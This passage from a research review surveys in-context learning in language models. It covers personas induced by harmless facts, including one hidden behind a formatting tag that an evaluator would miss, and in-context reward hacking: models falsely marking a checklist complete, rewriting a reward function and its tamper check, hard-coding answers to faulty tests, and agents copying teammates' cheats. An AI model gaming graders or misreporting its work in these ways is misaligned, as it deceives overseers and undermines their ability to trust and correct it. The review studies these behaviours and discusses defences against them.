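Bigelow and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 8B by asking whether it would say certain statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 sample answers that fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In their equation, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence, so their effects on the log odds should add up.

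The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answers. It also predicted how many examples would switch the model from one personality to the other, with a correlation of 0.97. These results suggest that starting tendency and accumulated evidence are separate quantities in the model, and that a developer could estimate that number of examples in advance. The tests covered small models and choices between two alternatives, and the equation describes average behaviour better than individual answers.

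Bigelow and colleagues also gave the model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, so it had to learn an arbitrary new rule from the examples. The results followed a similar S-shaped pattern, so a curve that fits the Bayesian equation is not evidence that the examples merely brought out a character the model already knew.

### How Bayesian the models are

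Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. If a model has seen results for 50 patients in a drug trial and then invents results for 50 more, its predictions should not change on average, because it has learned nothing new about the drug. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings. It held when the models invented only a little data, but their predictions drifted over longer runs.

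The discrepancy persists in newer models. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence spread over several turns of a conversation. Larger models accumulated the evidence better, but their updates matched the correct answer only occasionally. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs in context.

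Order effects in many-shot attacks also depart from the simple form of Bayes' rule, in which a product of likelihood ratios is the same in any order. In Dai and Patel's tests, the most recent examples had the most influence. A more elaborate Bayesian model could explain this by assuming that the speaker's character may change during the conversation, which would make recent behaviour more informative. But each such adjustment makes the theory harder to refute. It is safest to use Bayes' rule as an approximate description of how average behaviour changes with the number of examples, not as the procedure that models carry out.

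### Personas from harmless facts

If examples work by suggesting a character for the model to adopt, they don't need to contain any bad conduct. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (February 2026). They filled the model's context with questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. No single answer identified him, and none expressed a political or moral opinion.

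With about 6 of these facts in its context, the model identified as Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name, parents and birth. Another model rated the alignment of its answers to five unrelated questions, and the average score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. Some of these questions are likely to draw a dictator's answer, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its score on the five questions stayed between 70 and 80.

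Berczi and colleagues argue that the switch happens because one character can explain many details at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 1 in 10 chance of giving each odd answer for some unrelated reason, and that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the speaker is Hitler, who would give all of them. After five odd answers, the two explanations are about equally likely. After six, the speaker is ten times more likely to be Hitler than to be the Assistant giving six odd answers by coincidence.

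A larger study by Kim, Berczi and Ududec covered nine personas and thirteen models. The rate at which models identified with the persona passed 50% after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas produced almost no misalignment even when the models adopted them fully, while models given harmful personas expressed those personas' typical views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. The misalignment therefore came from the character the facts described, not from the format or the amount of text. Content filters flagged only 3% of these inputs, compared with 24% to 33% of inputs that directly instructed the model to take on the persona. A classifier that checks each statement separately has little to detect, since each one is true and harmless.

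*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes an even fainter cue. Models inferred an earlier persona from its yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions, and acted on that inference when answering questions about safety. Every persona was asked the same questions, so only the pattern of answers could have revealed which persona it was.

Examples in the context can also make a model adopt a persona only under certain conditions. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler, marked with a formatting tag, with an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. When the next question had the tag, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time. Without the tag, it stayed close to its normal behaviour. Moving the tag to the assistant-style answers reversed the pattern. An evaluator who did not know about the tag could test the model in the same conversation and see an ordinary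 assistant.

Examples can also partly restore alignment that training has removed. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then put ordinary assistant answers in its context. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. This is consistent with training setting a prior that the context has to overcome.

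### Where the account fails

Three other sets of examples, consisting of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change, even when Berczi and colleagues used as many as 90 examples. In earlier research, however, a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names began to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. So training and context are not interchangeable, although many of their effects are similar.

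Berczi and colleagues suggest that lists of cities or dishes do not point to any character the model learned well in training. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and a Bayesian can explain almost any failure by assuming that the prior was too low. Better support comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which applied the same method to 15 historical personas. With 32 facts in its context, Llama 3.3 70B identified with the persona in 50% of its answers on average, but the rate was 80% to 100% for the more famous figures and zero for the more obscure ones. We would expect this pattern if the facts work by pointing the model to someone it had already learned about in training.

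A more basic objection is that the model may just be playing a role. In a comment on the post by Berczi and colleagues, a reader described putting 15 of the facts into a single user message. Llama 3.3 70B often discussed the person as someone else, remarking that the user seemed to be assembling a biographical profile. The format may explain part of the difference, since Liu and colleagues also found that some models respond much more to text presented as the assistant's own earlier answers. But Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that persona induction through context "is largely role-play".

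Sturgeon and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the model using truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, should say that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, as scientists then believed. Facts in the context changed what the model said, but its internal representations of the ether claim and others like it stayed close to those of ordinary falsehoods. The probes may be tracking how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

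Even fine-tuning a Llama model to speak as a historical figure barely changed these representations. When challenged, the model defended the figure's false beliefs only 14% of the time. A Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on harmful material defended false statements 56% of the time, and its representations shifted much further. Models can therefore make similar statements after very different internal changes.

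A persona acquired from context can also have little effect on what the model does. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope* (June 2026), induced the fictional villain Voldemort in GPT-4.1 in several ways and measured how far its answers moved towards harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 32 facts in its context, the model introduced itself as Voldemort but scored only 0.09, and it refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. With a short instruction to be Voldemort and answer everything in character, it gave that advice and scored 0.64. When the instruction contained only the name, it scored 0.18. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely responded to the facts.

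### Selecting a character or teaching a skill

Role-play can still cause harm, since an agent that deletes a file while playing a villain has still deleted the file. But if the model is playing a role, the behaviour may not last as long or spread as far. A role can end when someone questions it or when the conversation turns to a request the model firmly refuses, and it may influence some kinds of decision but not others.

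The persona experiments also suggest that examples can select a known character without teaching the model a new skill. Six facts about Hitler's habits contain no information about his opinions, so the opinions the model expressed must have come from its general training. Examples of cheating could work the same way, by making the model more likely to continue as a dishonest programmer than as an honest one. The model would then cheat more often, perhaps in ways the examples never showed, but using only methods it already knew.

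Examples that lead a model to adopt a character it learned in training could still weaken oversight, since general training data includes many accounts of people deceiving auditors and hiding mistakes. But adopting a character cannot give the model knowledge of a particular overseer's weaknesses if that knowledge is in neither its training data nor its context. To get past an unfamiliar check, the model would have to work out those weaknesses itself or learn from the results of its own attempts.

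## Learning to cheat from feedback on earlier attempts

A model can also learn about an overseer solely from the results of its own attempts. Many agents submit work, receive a score or an error message and try again, with every earlier attempt still in their context. The agent can use each score to infer something about how the grader works and, potentially, how to exploit it. Researchers call the resulting misconduct in-context reward hacking.

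### Early studies of self-refinement

Two studies from 2024 introduced the idea but defined it differently. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to make them more engaging to simulated readers. The model succeeded, but as a side effect the tweets also became more toxic.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for something closer to cheating, where a judge's scores rise but the work does not improve by the judge's own criteria. They used GPT-3.5 both to edit college application essays and to judge them, scoring each from 1 to 10 and suggesting changes. Each of the 23 essays went through five rounds. Three people then scored every version using the same written criteria, and none of them saw two versions from the same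 sequence of revisions. The judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the judge having taken part in the conversation. The gap between judge and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The researchers suspected that the author and judge were susceptible to the same shortcuts because they were the same model. But the second copy was the same model too, so shared weaknesses cannot fully explain the inflation. The conversation probably changed the judge's standards as well as the author's writing. If so, clearing the judge's context before each assessment would prevent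 much of the inflation.

With GPT-4 in both roles, the inflation was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

### Attempt, score, reflection and retry

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback could lead a model to a specific dishonest act it would otherwise almost never commit. It used slightly modified tasks from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), which had speculated that the worst of the dishonest acts in those tasks might be too complex for a model to discover by exploring.

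In the main task, a busy user asks the model to look at a checklist for an expensive experiment that is already running, and to record in a file whether every item was done. Some items that were assigned to the model itself are unfinished. Recording that everything is complete earns a score of 1, and any other outcome earns −1. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The model attempts the task with a few command-line tools.
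2. It sees its score, and the sequence ends if the score is high enough.
3. If the score is too low, a prompt tells the model to reflect on how it could do better.
4. The model tries again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in its context.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cheated in 2% of these sequences, but never in 10,240 separate trials that each allowed one attempt and gave no feedback. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview cheated at rates just above zero without feedback, and the highest rate among them with feedback was 97%. The more capable models tended to find the cheat more often and after fewer reflections.

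### Whether extra attempts explain the result

Some of this increase would have happened even if the models had learned nothing, because a sequence gives them more chances. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,240 single-attempt trials, so its value of p is unknown. If p were above about 0.03%, the chance of seeing no successes in that many trials would be less than 5%. With 0.03% as the upper limit, ten independent attempts would produce a success at most about 0.3% of the time, roughly a seventh of the observed rate. A companion test that also covered the other tasks used sequences of five or ten attempts. Even if the main test allowed more, it would take about 69 independent attempts at this rate to reach 2%.

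The same calculation gives a similar result for larger models. O1-mini cheated in 1.1% of 256 single attempts, so ten independent attempts would include at least one case of cheating about 10% of the time, far below the highest rates that McKee-Reid and colleagues observed with feedback.

Extra attempts are therefore a poor explanation for the cheating, and something in the context must have made it more likely. The experiment does not show which part, because the model saw its failed attempts, its scores and an instruction to reflect, and no comparison group received only some of these. The score was also unusually informative. The model had to record the checklist as either complete or incomplete, so a low score for one answer pointed to the other. A model could arrive at the lie by elimination, without understanding anything else about the grader. GPT-4o-mini did not do so in 98% of sequences,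 which could reflect honesty or just weak reasoning.

### How far the reflection result goes

Models could not get a high score on these tasks without cheating. In ordinary work, a low score usually means the work needs improving, and an agent that works harder may pass honestly. The results therefore show what models do when honest attempts repeatedly score low and a prompt keeps asking for improvement, which is a much narrower situation than receiving feedback in general.

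Some of the apparent cheats may also have been misunderstandings. In many transcripts the model's reasoning was not clearly deceptive, and it sometimes tried to finish the outstanding items, although the instructions said it was too late. Under the detailed scoring rules, a false claim was enough to earn the reward, even if the model hid nothing. McKee-Reid and colleagues recorded separately whether the model had also altered the checklist so that the user would not notice.

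The most serious task gave the model access to a mock version of the code that calculated its reward. The user asked how many rounds of training had taken place, but no file contained the answer. The model had to rewrite the reward function to cheat, and it also had to change a test that checked for tampering to escape detection. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini tampered with the reward through reflection alone.

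GPT-4o-mini tampered with its reward only after fine-tuning. McKee-Reid and colleagues collected successful cheats on the easier tasks, trained the model on them, and then gave it a single attempt at the reward task. When the training cheats came from sequences with reflection, the model tampered with its reward in two of three training runs, though very rarely. When they came from single attempts, it never did, but two of those three runs stopped early because they had produced too few cheats to train on. Reflection may therefore have mattered mainly because it produced more cheats for training. A cheat that a model finds in its context can end up in its weights if a developer trains on high-scoring attempts without checking how the model achieved them.

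Each sequence ended at the first success, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have used the same approach on a different task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides some evidence that models keep using a cheat once they find it. Models that remembered earlier games usually needed several games to find a hack, but then almost always repeated it.

### When the model can read the tests

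Feedback seems to make less difference when the cheat is easy to find. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so only a cheat could pass, as in Vaid's problems. The agents could read and edit the test files, although they were instructed not to edit them and to prioritize the specification.

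Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on a set of realistic software repairs with contradictory tests. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The increase is small compared with what chance alone could produce. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of being a cheat, ten submissions would include at least one cheat 98% of the time. Cheating therefore seems to have depended much more on the agent and the task than on the number of submissions.

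This comparison probably understates the effect of feedback. The agents could run code and read the tests, so even those with only one submission could have checked their work and discovered the contradiction before submitting.

Giving models an alternative to passing the tests made a much larger difference for some of them. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The effect of a low score on cheating depends on what else the model is told it may do.

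### When feedback is wrong

Feedback can also corrupt honest work. The coding study in *COBALT*, first posted in February 2026, tested what happens when a faulty test rejects a model's correct program. In each of 184 programming problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests and left the other tests intact. The model could revise its program up to eight times, and after each version it saw one test that the program had failed. It could not see or change the rest of the tests. A separate set of correct tests, hidden from the model, measured whether the program worked.

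All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate as they revised. For most of them, accuracy fell most in the first revision. Claude's accuracy kept falling, although it had steadily improved on the original problems with correct tests.

The researchers sorted the harmful changes into three main kinds. Hard-coding adds a special case for the faulty test, logic overfitting changes the program's general logic to fit that test, and semantic drift produces a program that breaks the original specification or solves a different problem. The researchers used GPT-5 to label the changes after finding that it agreed with their own labels on 47 of 50 examples. Semantic drift made up 40% to 70% of the errors for most models, and hard-coding was comparatively rare.

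It is hard to call drift cheating. A programmer who sees a failing test may reasonably conclude that they misread the problem, and a model that does the same has trusted its overseer too much, without trying to deceive anyone. Satisfying a false test also earned the model no credit on the hidden tests. The study is therefore weak evidence that models learn to exploit graders, but good evidence that feedback in context can override a correct understanding of the task. Drift can also be harder to notice than hard-coded answers, because a reviewer who looks only for those would miss a program that consistently solves the wrong problem.

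GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen most recently, so it often undid a bad change when a correct test appeared. Claude's mistakes more often accumulated. The judge found 879 harmful revisions by GPT-5 across 30 problems and 698 by Claude across 57 problems. Ranking the models by the number of harmful revisions alone would therefore make GPT-5 look less reliable, although it solved more problems.

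Training changed how strongly two small open models responded to bad feedback. The researchers counted harmful revisions before and after reinforcement learning on programming, and again after training that included faulty tests:

| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

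Ordinary training had rewarded the models for improving their programs in response to test results, so they may have learned to rely on those results too much. About half of the trained Qwen model's harmful revisions were hard-coded answers. When its training included cases with false feedback, this model's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, whereas the version trained without them fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. The added caution made the model slightly worse on a separate set of new problems with correct tests. Semantic drift remained the most common error, or tied for most common, in both models.

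### Longer projects and newer agents

In longer projects, an agent may receive feedback on dozens of versions of a large program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models 30 programs to write, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The measure of hacking was

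Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Almost every agent did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but more rounds of feedback did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. For the Codex and Claude agents, the gap grew in the later rounds. This partly reflects a broad definition of cheating, which includes more than deliberate exploits, which Zhao and colleagues found were rare. In one database project, the agent improved only what the feedback measured. Each command worked alone but not in combination, so the program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

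In one blatant exploit, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, where its own "compiler" looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

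The cheat was kept partly because a separate search program chose between versions using the visible score. Such a program can select a cheat even if the model learns nothing from feedback, because the model only has to produce the cheat once. Experiments that report a model's best score after several tries combine this selection with learning from context, so they can make the model look more adaptive than it is.

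But selecting by score does not always favour agents that cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote the software around AI agents and used a numerical grade to choose which versions to develop. On 38 held-out test cases that involved writing fast low-level code, later agents cheated less often than earlier ones. The designers had kept the grade separate from the signal that agents optimised while working, which may have helped, but they could not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

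## Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent in a team can learn from other agents' attempts as well as its own. Teams often keep a shared record of finished work for members to build on, and a single cheat in that record can reach every agent that opens it. In November 2026, Vaid reported 17 experiments on what agents do after seeing such a cheat. Vaid fixed the design, predictions and analysis of each experiment before running it.

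### How the experiments worked

All the experiments used the faulty-test problems described earlier, which an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Each agent had a private copy of the files, five simple tools and up to 20 tool calls.

Agents in teams could also open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with a label. The system normally labelled code automatically, as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. It therefore rejected every honest program, since these all failed the visible tests, and accepted every successful cheat.

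| Question | What differed between groups | Experiments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does cheating start by itself? | Working alone, with or without a sample cheat; working in live teams of 4 or 16 | 2 | 1,944 |
| Does a teammate's cheat spread? | Who wrote the cheat, how many teammates had cheated, which model read it | 3 | 2,822 |
| Does rejection stop it? | Labels, statements about acceptance, audits, an AI reviewer | 5 | 2,808 |
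| Does cheating carry over to a new problem? | Continuing one conversation, or passing on notes | 2 | 1,176 |
| Does it spread through large groups? | Network shape, team size, teammates who failed honestly | 2 | 10,121 |
| Do warnings help? | Where the warning appeared, how many there were, whether the cheat had been accepted | 3 | 1,240 |

The total of 20,111 counts each agent once for every round it took part in. There were roughly 12,000 distinct agents. About 80% of the total ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results are much more certain for that model than for any other.

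To identify cheats, a program flagged suspicious submissions. Language models then read all of the flagged submissions and a tenth of the rest, without being told which group each agent belonged to. They counted a submission as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the faulty test, so the figures are somewhat conservative.

### The effect of seeing a cheat

Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In a live team, this comparison could be misleading because teammates work on the same problem, and a problem that leads one to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. Vaid therefore took the code of a real cheater from the live teams, planted it in the records of new agents and changed one feature at a time. In one of these experiments, 96% of agents cheated when the planted code was labeled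 "accepted", so seeing the cheat does seem to cause agents to cheat.

Experiments that plant the first cheat don't measure how often agents would cheat without one. In the live teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, after the system told them that work passing the visible tests is accepted. But these agents had no honest way to pass. In ordinary work, most tasks can be done honestly, so first cheats are presumably rarer.

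The gap between 94% and 4% also depends on a particularly low baseline. Agents that had seen no accepted cheat behaved very differently from one experiment to the next:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An empty team record, with no statement about acceptance | 6% |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and the statement that passing work is accepted | 33% |
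| The same statement, working alone | 44% |
| A record with no accepted cheats, in the experiment that varied their number | 44% |

Seeing a teammate's cheat raised the cheating rate by about 90 percentage points when agents had little other reason to cheat. When a third or more of the agents would have cheated anyway, it could have raised the rate by only 50 or 60 points.

Some models did not follow this pattern. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though that result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so its result cannot be attributed to any one feature of Anthropic's training. Hu and colleagues also found a different ranking, with an earlier Claude model among the most likely to copy.

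### Method or permission

A model that sees a teammate's cheat accepted gets both a working method and a sign that the method is tolerated. Vaid tested these separately, as reported earlier, and a sentence saying that passing work is accepted raised cheating much more than an anonymous snippet of cheating code did.

The agents that read the sentence (30 of 68 cheated) worked alone, while those that did not (4 of 68 cheated) were in teams with an empty record, so the groups differed in more than whether they had read it. A fairer comparison is between those same team agents (6% cheated) and agents in the first round of the live teams, who also had an empty record but had read the sentence (33% cheated). The sentence's effect is smaller in this comparison but still larger than the snippet's.

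The two effects also seem to reinforce each other. The snippet multiplied the odds of cheating by about 3.5, and the sentence multiplied them by between 8 and 13, depending on the comparison. If the two acted independently, together they would raise a lone agent's starting rate of 7% to between 66% and 76%. The observed rate was 94% or more. The calculation is rough because the groups are small and come from different experiments, but the excess makes sense because a label on a teammate's code shows that the system accepted this particular breach of the rules, while the sentence describes only how the system treats passing work in general.

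The sentence about acceptance may not amount to permission, since it tells the agent what the grader checks but doesn't lift the ban on special treatment of test inputs. An agent could read it as a description of the goal or as a hint that nobody checks anything else. Work by Zhong and colleagues suggests that models lean towards the first reading when instructions are loose. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of a set of contradictory problems even when the prompt didn't mention passing the tests and asked them only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Vaid's rules were closer to the strict instructions that, as reported earlier, nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating, so the sentence about acceptance may have worked by undoing part of the rules' effect.

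In an independent experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) put 1,260 agents running on seven models into teams of three. Each member of a team got a different problem with one faulty test, so that no agent could copy another's code. In some teams, a scripted fourth member then said that it had hardcoded the expected value and that everyone does so with broken tests. In others, it said that it had followed the specification and reported the problem, or it stayed silent.

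With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The teammate's admission of cheating raised this to 66.2%, about 14 more agents out of 420. The honest message lowered it to 55.7%, about 30 fewer.

The agents' instructions help explain why the admission had such a small effect compared with Vaid's 90 points. Every agent in Ozer and colleagues' teams read that the task is accepted when all tests pass, and that its own three previous attempts had failed and drawn criticism. Most would have cheated whatever their teammate said. The effect also differed between models, which the averages hide. Some of these models had never cheated in the group's earlier work and one had always cheated, and Ozer and colleagues found that a teammate mattered only for models that did not already consistently cheat or consistently avoid it. They estimate that the admission roughly doubled the odds of cheating, which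 is well above what the raw percentages imply, probably because the estimate compares agents running on the same model.

Even allowing for this, a teammate's word, without code or an official verdict, seems to have little influence on whether agents cheat. It did change how they described their conduct. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% wrote that cheating was normal after reading the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate stayed silent. Some agents therefore adopted the excuse, though few of them needed it to cheat.

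Tolerance can also be studied where there is no method to learn. In Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, twelve models chose a supplier for a company under an environmental regulation that favoured expensive certified vendors. A model could break the rule simply by choosing a different supplier from the list. News that another company had been fined raised compliance sharply in several models. When the stated penalties were weak, compliance rose from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance overall, but the drop was significant in only two of the twelve models, at 41 points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

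Vaid cites this study to support the permission account, and it shows that what happens to others can change what a model does. But the support is uneven, because only two models responded to the escaped audit. More should have responded if learning that a peer got away with something were enough. The strong effect in Vaid's teams probably requires an official verdict on a concrete piece of work that the agent can imitate.

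Agents may also infer a group norm from their teammates' behavior, as a new employee does by watching colleagues. Current models are not very good at this. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by, and publicly marked every violation with a red cross. After 200 steps of observation, the best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models could sometimes correct themselves after their own violations but learned little from those of others. This setting, a grid of moving figures, is very different from a programming team, where agents can read the verdict in words beside the code. Still, the result makes it less likely that Vaid's agents were drawing subtle inferences from their teammates' conduct.

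### Cheats that the system rejected

Nearly every agent copied a planted cheat labelled "accepted", and most also copied one labelled "rejected", so permission alone does not explain the copying.

This looks like strong evidence for the method, though agents may have found the label unconvincing. Those that read the labels had generally also read that passing the visible tests earns acceptance, and they could run the tests and see the cheat pass. Honest work fails the faulty test and is also labelled "rejected", so the label gave agents no reason to prefer honesty. The line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater was harder to dismiss, but even with that line, 68% of agents cheated.

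The AI reviewer mentioned earlier, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, was another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna. Workers running on the same model then saw the cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of the 172 (34%) still cheated on the problem they had to solve. They are unlikely to have cheated out of ignorance, since the same model almost always recognised this kind of code as a violation when it had to judge it.

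It is less clear how much of the 34% is due to copying. The rate is far above the 4% among agents that had seen only honest work, but almost identical to the 33% that cheated in the first round of the live teams without having seen anything. The experiment had no group of workers whose record contained no cheat, so there is no way to tell how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway.

Research on single agents may explain why rejection protects so little. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to repeat one of their own actions after seeing it fail. Given four candidate actions, the average probability they assigned to the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Agent software normally keeps the failed action in the context, followed by the error message, on the assumption that the model will then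 avoid it.

Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. This separated the effect of the action's presence in the context from the effect of the reported outcome, and the action's presence accounted for 83% of the increase. Agents may likewise copy a rejected cheat from a team record because the code is there, even though it is labelled as rejected. The comparison is loose, because Gumaan's models repeated exact strings, while the cheating agents in Vaid's opening experiment wrote their own code, and GPT-5.6 Luna is far more capable than a model with a billion parameters.

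### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built networks with 256 positions and placed one cheater in each. Live agents filled 191 positions, and scripted agents filled the other 65. In the clustered networks, the agents were arranged on a grid that wrapped around at the edges, and each could see the work of six neighbours. Other networks had random links. Every network ran for four rounds.

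Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a cheater has six neighbours, of whom between four and five are live agents, a 44% rate would produce about two new cheaters in the next round. That is enough for cheating to grow until the neighbourhoods overlap. But growth on the grid is slow because a copied cheat can move only one step per round. There are 3r(r + 1) positions within r steps of a cheater, so after four rounds copying alone could have reached at most 60 of the other 255 positions. Random links provide shortcuts that would let cheating spread much faster.

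The 44% is lower than the 94% in small teams, perhaps because most of the visible record is still honest when one of six neighbours cheats. Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may also arise because an agent that starts cheating by itself can influence its neighbours. If it cheats again in a later round, it then counts as a cheater with cheating neighbours, even though it influenced them first. Some agents did cheat before any neighbour had. The planted cheater guards against this problem only for the agents next to it.

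### Whether cheating carries over to a new problem

Vaid concludes that cheating generalises to new tasks. The best evidence is the earlier comparison of agents that solved two problems in one conversation. On the second problem, which started with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the rest. Each group had 84 conversations, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

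Although the second record was empty, the agent's context still contained the teammate's accepted cheat and usually the agent's own cheating program. The agent may have cheated again because it had seen the teammate's cheat or because it had just cheated itself. Liu and colleagues found that some models follow their own apparent earlier answers much more than documents, which makes the second explanation plausible. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to show agents a transcript in which they had read the cheat but solved the first problem honestly.

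The difference almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%, when a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes. With 168 agents in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Notes are a basic form of persistent memory, and these passed on little or none of the effect.

Vaid gave a second problem to four separate networks, and none of their 3,055 agents cheated. This result shows that a planted cheat can fail to spread at all. It does not test whether cheating carries over from one problem to another, because these agents had never worked on the first problem.

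The figure of 3,055 is less impressive than it looks, because it counts 764 agents once in each of four rounds and most of them never saw a cheat. If every planted cheater had six neighbours, at most 24 positions across the four networks were next to one. Even so, if those neighbours had copied at rates close to those seen elsewhere, some cheating would almost certainly have followed, so the spread must depend heavily on the problem. Most of these experiments average over a handful of problems, which could hide much of this variation.

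All the problems in the teammate experiments had the same sort of flaw and grader. Zhong and colleagues describe other ways of passing contradictory tests, such as redefining what "equal" means or counting how often a test has called the program. In their experiments, OpenAI's models used a mixture of such tricks, whereas Claude models mostly edited the test files. The teammate experiments did not test whether agents that had read one trick would go on to use another, and they included no overseer that the agents were trying to deceive. The evidence supports the second of the four degrees of generalisation set out earlier, the same trick on a new task, and only while the earlier cheat remains in the conversation.

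### Warnings from honest agents

Vaid also tested whether cheating falls when an honest agent points out the problem. In the first test, Vaid took a record containing an accepted cheat and added a note from an honest agent that had aborted the task. The note did not reduce cheating. In another experiment, the honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and cheating fell. But that record had no labels and lacked the sentence about acceptance, so the different result could be due to either where the warning appeared or the lack of an official verdict.

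The next experiment varied where the warning appeared (in the record, in the chat or nowhere) and whether the cheat was accepted or unlabelled. Vaid concludes that a warning works before the system has accepted the cheat but largely fails afterwards. Honest agents are therefore at a disadvantage wherever an automatic check labels work immediately, because their objections will usually come after the label.

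In Ozer and colleagues' teams, an honest example reduced cheating more than a dishonest one increased it, although every agent knew that only passing work counted. The honest message described a legitimate alternative that many agents may not have considered under pressure to pass, rather than warning them against cheating. Ozer and colleagues also told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed their chat, expecting them to talk less about their tasks, as the instructions required. Instead, such talk doubled, so knowing that a person was reading did not make the agents more obedient. They may have treated the chat as a place to report the faulty test to someone in authority.

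Vaid suggests that systems should withhold the "accepted" label until work has passed hidden tests, and give honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Hiding the tests altogether, a more drastic measure, cut successful cheating to nearly zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved honest performance and prevented tampering, but agents could still write special cases for the inputs they had seen.

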